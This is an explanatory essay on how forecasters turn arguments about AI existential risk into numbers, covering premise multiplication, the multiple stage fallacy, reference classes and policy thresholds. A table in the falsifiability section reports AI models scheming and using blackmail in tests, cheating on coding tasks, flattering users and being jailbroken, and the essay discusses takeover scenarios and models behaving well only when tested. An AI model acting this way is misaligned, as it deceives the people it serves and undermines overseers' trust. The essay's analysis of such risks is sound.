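A forecaster who can't decide whom to trust can try to estimate the risk herself. People who have read the same arguments give estimates from about 0.1% to near certainty, and much of the difference comes from how they turn the arguments into a number. Some split the catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. Others start from a theory of where AI development leads, or from the record of earlier technologies, and some think nobody should give a number.

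### Multiplying six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits one route to catastrophe into six premises. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or hacking, make plans, and understand how power over people would help them. The probability given for each premise assumes that the earlier premises are true.

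| By 2070... | Probability |
|---|---|
| people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| they have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
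| that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He considered all these figures tentative, and called the 5% a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, even without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

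He had also tried to allow for the fact that detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and that most of the people he discussed AI with already worried about it. So his 5% is closer to an all-things-considered credence than to an independent impression.

The table shows which disagreements matter most. A forecaster who is certain the technology will arrive by 2070 can replace the 65% with 100%, but this raises the product only to 8%. Changing both 40% figures to 60% instead raises the product to nearly 12%.

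Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He used a shorter version with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and multiplied them to get a 77% chance of catastrophe. That is 15 times Carlsmith's figure, and hardly any of the gap comes from timelines. If the systems arrive by 2070, the chance of catastrophe is 8% using Carlsmith's numbers and 90% using Soares's.

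Part of this gap comes from their different views of how people would respond to a serious accident. Soares thought they would learn little, and cited the world's weak response to the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, but noted that much smaller disasters, such as Chernobyl, had turned people against nuclear power. He imagined an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, and expected governments to respond with research bans. Soares agreed that this might change minds, but thought an AI that could do that much harm could probably kill everyone.

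### The multiple stage fallacy

Soares also objected to the method itself. If a forecaster tries to look reasonably unsure about every step, her answer depends mostly on how many steps she lists:

| Probability of each of six premises | Product |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |

Someone who gives each of six claims an 80% chance may feel that she has accepted the whole argument, but multiplying those chances gives about 26%, so she thinks the conclusion is probably false. Soares's own estimates have the same problem. He got 69% when he went through all six of Carlsmith's premises, compared with 77% when he used three.

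Yudkowsky calls this the *multiple stage fallacy*. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, Trump had passed four stages by the following March, and prediction markets then gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 25%.

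In a passage that Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suggests that Silver imagined the late stages as they looked in 2015, rather than asking what he would believe about Trump after seeing him win the early ones. The other two mistakes Yudkowsky lists are forgetting that there may be several ways to reach an outcome and avoiding probabilities near 0% or 100%.

The first mistake can be very large when the steps share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI developers are careless. If they are, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if they aren't, each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, every step looks like a coin flip, and multiplying six of them gives 1.6%. The correct answer is

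½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

A forecaster can still get 27% by multiplying the probabilities of the six steps, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, the developers are probably careless, so the second has an 82% chance. The third then has an 89% chance, and the last three have about 90% each.

The error comes from poorly chosen probabilities, so the remedy is to choose better ones. A commenter on *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* jokingly uses the term "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the belief that the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is false. Yudkowsky advises people not to reason in stages at all, but guessing the final probability directly can also go wrong, because the forecaster may overlook a necessary step.

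Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many things to be true, and that it is then right to multiply the probabilities. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thought that a good list of premises reveals any shared cause, and that "AI arrives", "making it safe is hard" and "we fail" are separate claims that any version of the argument needs. He accepted that his fourth and fifth premises might be more closely linked than his numbers implied.

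### Which side gets the multiplication?

Soares thought it mattered even more that Carlsmith had multiplied the probabilities of steps towards catastrophe rather than steps towards survival. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, since a competent field might solve the problem in 15 years, for example.

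If every part has a 50% chance, the way a forecaster splits the question settles the risk before she has considered any evidence:

| How she splits the question | Risk with 3 parts | Risk with 6 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs every part | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Survival needs every part | 87.5% | 98.4% |

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the lower row as the same mistake in reverse. Pessimists who list everything that could go wrong are prone to it. In the dialogue that prompted the joke about the fallacy, a character asks whether a pessimist's case amounts to naming 24 independent things that could go wrong and demanding a 99.6% chance of success on each. The overall chance of survival would then be 91%, but it would fall to 8% if the chance of success on each were 90%.

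*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) begins its calculation with ways that humanity might survive. For example, AI might never become extremely powerful, or people might detect and disable any system that wanted to destroy them. Humanity is destroyed only if every story fails. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) presents this as a reversal of the usual debate, since it starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and asks what could save us. But the probability of catastrophe is still calculated by multiplying, in this case the probabilities that each story fails, so each new survival story lowers the estimate, and leaving one out makes it too high.

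The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog used a similar method when he reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe, 70% that better methods work if it doesn't, 60% that people shut the AI down after a near miss, and 20% that it couldn't defeat humanity anyway. The risk is the chance that all five fail:

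0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

He knew about the fallacy and said he had assumed at each stage that the earlier protections had failed. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, doubts this in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. To mock the habit of taking an outside view of each stage, Harms supposes that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in any given year. This seemingly cautious figure gives a 63% chance of ruin over a century.

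Harms has a good case on the second and third safeguards. If ordinary training fails to make AI safe, the problem is probably harder than people hoped, so better methods are less likely to work too. Lowering their chance of success from 70% to 40% doubles the estimate to 5%. Lowering the chance of a shutdown from 60% to 30% as well raises it to 9%, which is still far below Soares's estimate.

Forecasters have to add other routes separately. Bentham's Bulldog puts the risk from people misusing AI at 8%, and Harms mentions that humans might gradually lose control as AI outcompetes them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a single multiplication hides these differences. It adds the risk of existential outcomes that involve a sudden catastrophe to the risk of those that don't.

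Even with the premises fixed, the estimate can depend on which average is used. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, gets about 1.6% by treating each premise as a wide range of values. He thinks ordinary averages mislead when the possible risks differ by factors of a hundred or more. But suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 21%. Her chance of dying is the ordinary average, 11%. The geometric mean is under 5%, and using it would lead her to accept a bad bet on her own life. Commenters on the piece disputed which average to use, though some thought a geometric mean was reasonable for combining different people's opinions.

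### Predicting the endpoint

Yudkowsky and Soares base their estimate on where they expect AI development to end, rather than on multiplying probabilities. They claim in their book that this endpoint is easier to predict than the path to it. A chess novice who plays the best program can be sure she will lose, although she can't predict its moves. They think something similar holds for humanity and any superintelligence that people build with methods like today's.

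They argue that training an AI to behave well doesn't reliably make it want what its developers want. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but we ended up with other desires too, such as a love of ice cream. They expect that an AI will likewise acquire strange preferences, which it can satisfy better without us. Developers can correct a weak AI, but their methods have to work the first time on one that is strong enough to kill everyone.

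An endpoint is easy to predict if nearly every path leads to it. The novice loses because the program can recover from almost any position she reaches. Similarly, even a small yearly risk makes ruin likely over a long enough time. At 3% a year, the chance of ruin within a century is 95%, though nobody could predict the year. But this assumes the risk stays at 3%, and people might lower it as they learn. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a reason why learning won't help, and their claim that the methods must work the first time is meant to provide one.

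The book's title is also conditional. To turn it into a probability that people will die, a forecaster still has to multiply her confidence in the title by the probability that someone builds superintelligence. If she is 95% sure of the title, but thinks there is only a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence before safety methods improve, her estimate is 57%. Harms notes that Yudkowsky and Soares call the title claim "an easy call" but don't say the same about whether people will build it soon. He also thinks non-experts make a mistake if this one short book leaves them as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares, whose confidence comes from years of failed attempts to find a solution. Readers don't have that experience, so they can only decide how much to trust the judgment of people who do.

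### What would count against the theory?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that no observation would change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and say their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They want the theory to make checkable predictions about weaker systems, and don't demand an example of a murderous superintelligence. Ngo asked for something similar from Yudkowsky's deep theories in 2021.

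The book's online appendix does offer evidence, mostly from AI models in use or being tested in 2025. Both sides accept that the models behaved as described but draw opposite conclusions.

| Observation | Yudkowsky and Soares | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 schemed and used blackmail in tests | It has drives its developers didn't intend | People scheme and blackmail too |
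| Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tasks | Its aims only partly match being helpful | Cheating is a real risk, but doesn't suggest extinction |
| Grok, xAI's chatbot, called itself "MechaHitler" | The same | Hitler was human, and most chatbots don't do this |
| Jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) make models act strangely | New situations may have the same effect | A superintelligence needn't face inputs chosen to trip it up |
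| Most conversations with AI are friendly | Training would make almost any AI sound friendly | This is direct evidence that AI is mostly safe |

The word "alien" makes the first three rows harder to judge. Blackmail is a familiar human behavior, as Barnett and colleagues say, but the danger comes from an AI pursuing aims that its developers didn't choose, and a very powerful AI with a ruthless person's aims could be dangerous enough. If a forecaster thinks such incidents had an 80% chance of happening under Yudkowsky and Soares's theory and a 60% chance under the rival theory, the incidents raise the odds in favor of the first theory by a third.

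The last row is weak evidence for similar reasons. Barnett and colleagues say that suspecting a friendly AI is like suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies plans to poison the office. Anyone can have secret motives, they argue, so we need specific evidence before we take the idea seriously. But we trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about people, including how rarely they poison each other when they could. We have no record of how AI systems behave when they could seize power and get away with it. Harms thinks current models look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do much harm. He also argues that training on human approval can teach a model to say what people want to hear, as when ChatGPT began to flatter its users after an update. He adds that an AI trained this way by slaveholders would have learned to defend slavery.

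More incidents of the same type may do little to settle the disagreement. Suppose a company catches an AI agent breaking into a computer to finish a task. Yudkowsky and Soares could cite this as evidence of an aim that its developers didn't intend. Barnett and colleagues could say it resembles the cheating they already list among the most plausible risks, and that the company can now fix it.

The two theories differ more clearly on whether such fixes will keep working. Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI made its models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 much easier to control by releasing them, finding problems and correcting them. They expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which, much like Microsoft, it is too powerful to switch off easily but unable to defeat humanity. If models become more capable for years while the fixes still hold in situations nobody trained them for, that should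 count against Yudkowsky and Soares. If models increasingly behave well only when they can tell they are being tested, that should count in their favor. Neither result would be decisive, because no one can test the final step safely.

Barnett and colleagues make a stronger argument about evolution. Evolution could shape our brains only through our genes, which contain none of what we learn in our lifetimes. Training directly adjusts every connection in an AI's network, which is more like how a brain learns. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too. This similarity to learning weakens the ice cream argument considerably, though children also learn things their parents never meant to teach.

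An unfalsifiable theory may still be true. Claims about what happens after AI becomes more powerful than people are hard to check in advance, whether they predict disaster or safety. A reader on the forum copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objected to accepting only empirical evidence. That objection is reasonable, but someone with no way to check the theory shouldn't be as confident in it as its proponents are. If the theory makes ruin 95% likely, and she gives it a 20% chance of being right and puts the risk at 3% otherwise, her estimate is about 21% (0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 3%), most of which depends on how much she trusts the theory.

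### Counting past technologies

Robin Hanson bases his low estimate on the same history of technology that made him doubt a lone AI could take over. He also considers it normal for descendants to differ from their ancestors and eventually replace them, and is willing to count AI among our descendants. This view bears on Carlsmith's sixth premise, that losing power to AI would be a catastrophe. Someone who gives that premise only a 30% chance but accepts all of Carlsmith's other numbers gets a risk estimate of 1.6%.

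In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because companies and governments need time to change how they work. That would give people time to notice problems and build defenses. They don't turn this argument into a probability of extinction, but a forecaster who agrees with them might try to.

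One simple method is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a sensible answer even if an event has never happened:

chance next time = (times it has happened + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2)

The counts for technologies below are only illustrative.

| Reference class | Cases | Ended in ruin | Chance next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions of any kind | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Technologies that transformed the economy | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
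| Other human species known to have met ours | 2 | 2 | 75% |

The choice of reference class changes the answer by a factor of 750. Each class also has an obvious flaw. Electricity doesn't make plans, as an advanced AI might. Neanderthals and Denisovans didn't design *Homo sapiens*, whereas people will control much of how they build AI. Carlsmith makes the same objection about design to a similar argument about chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans. He adds that chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but never controlled what happened to mice.

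The zeros in the first two rows are weaker evidence than they seem. No list could include an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to compile it. Deaths caused by AI so far aren't much help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal expects that a trend fitted to those deaths would give a tiny chance of extinction, but only from current AI, not the future systems that people worry about.

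If the forecaster can't choose between the classes, she could spread her credence over them. Suppose she gives 90% to economic technologies and 10% to rival human species. Her estimate is then about 12%, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the comparison with rival species, which she thinks is probably wrong. To lower the estimate much, she would have to explain why AI is so unlike a rival species, which means reasoning from a theory of AI again.

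### Declining to give a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't use such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they note that governments have to set priorities, and don't worry much about alien invasions. They argue that a probability needs a basis, such as insurers' records of past accidents or the well-tested physics astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. Extinction from AI, they say, has no suitable reference class or tested theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment, and expressing it as a percentage doesn't make it more reliable.

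This is a fair description of what Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog did, and neither would deny it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the risk into four components and likewise describes its values for them as rough guesses, loosely based on what experts have said. It uses these values as scenarios instead of predictions. It also notes that leaders of AI companies have put the risk at around 10–25% while continuing to build the technology.

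If nobody can estimate the risk, though, nobody can be confident that it is small enough to ignore, or that strict rules would do more harm than good. A government that does nothing about the risk of extinction from AI is acting as if the chance were low. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that probabilities let people see who forecasts AI progress well, and that policymakers can use them alongside scenarios and other tools. Her first point is strongest for questions that will be settled soon, but in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to their views on extinction.

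Policymakers can also describe their uncertainty in other ways, as Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends. One useful approach is to work out how high the risk would have to be before a policy was worth its cost:

break-even risk = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × loss in a catastrophe)

If we value 8 billion lives at $1 million each, losing them all would cost $8,000 trillion. A testing rule that costs $80 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is then worthwhile if the risk is above 0.01%. Even the tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is far above that. A long worldwide pause that costs $200 trillion and removes half the risk is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5%. The 2.6% that Bentham's Bulldog gives for misaligned AI is too low to justify the pause, Soares's 77% is easily high enough, and Carlsmith's original estimate is almost exactly at the threshold.

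An unreliable estimate of the risk is therefore good enough for some decisions and useless for others. The policy's effect is uncertain too. The testing rule might raise the risk, for example by driving developers to countries without rules. If it had a 40% chance of raising the risk by a tenth and a 60% chance of lowering it by a tenth, the break-even risk would be five times higher. If the two outcomes were equally likely, no estimate of the risk could justify the rule. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictive policies could well make the world less safe. That seems a better reason to hesitate over them than the lack of a reliable estimate.

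### Why the two camps stayed apart

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 discussions, people who were worried about AI and people who weren't spent many hours reading and debating but didn't resolve their disagreement about existential risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds.

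Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or one percentage point out of 20. The two groups' odds differ by a factor of about 200. Christiano's lost bet on the Olympiad at most doubled the odds in Yudkowsky's favor, and a skeptic would need nearly eight results that strong, all in the same direction, to reach 20%.

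The skeptics and the worried group agreed much more about the distant future. Asked about the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how quickly AI could cause serious harm, and whether that harm would amount to an existential catastrophe this century.

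Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) attributes much of the remaining gap to differing worldviews, including different views on who has the burden of proof. Nobody can say exactly how much worldviews contribute, because they affect how a person answers every other question. But the best short-term questions closed only 5% of the gap, which suggests that disagreement about the next few years doesn't explain most of it.

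Where someone places the burden of proof depends largely on the method they start with. A skeptic who starts with the record of earlier technologies wants strong evidence before expecting AI to cause extinction, while someone who starts with a theory of intelligent agents wants strong evidence before expecting people to control agents smarter than themselves. News that multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount doesn't shrink the 200-fold difference between them, as in Garfinkel's example of nuclear war.

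If a forecaster weights both groups equally, the plain average of their estimates is 10%, which is high enough to justify the $200 trillion pause, but the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%, which is too low to justify it.
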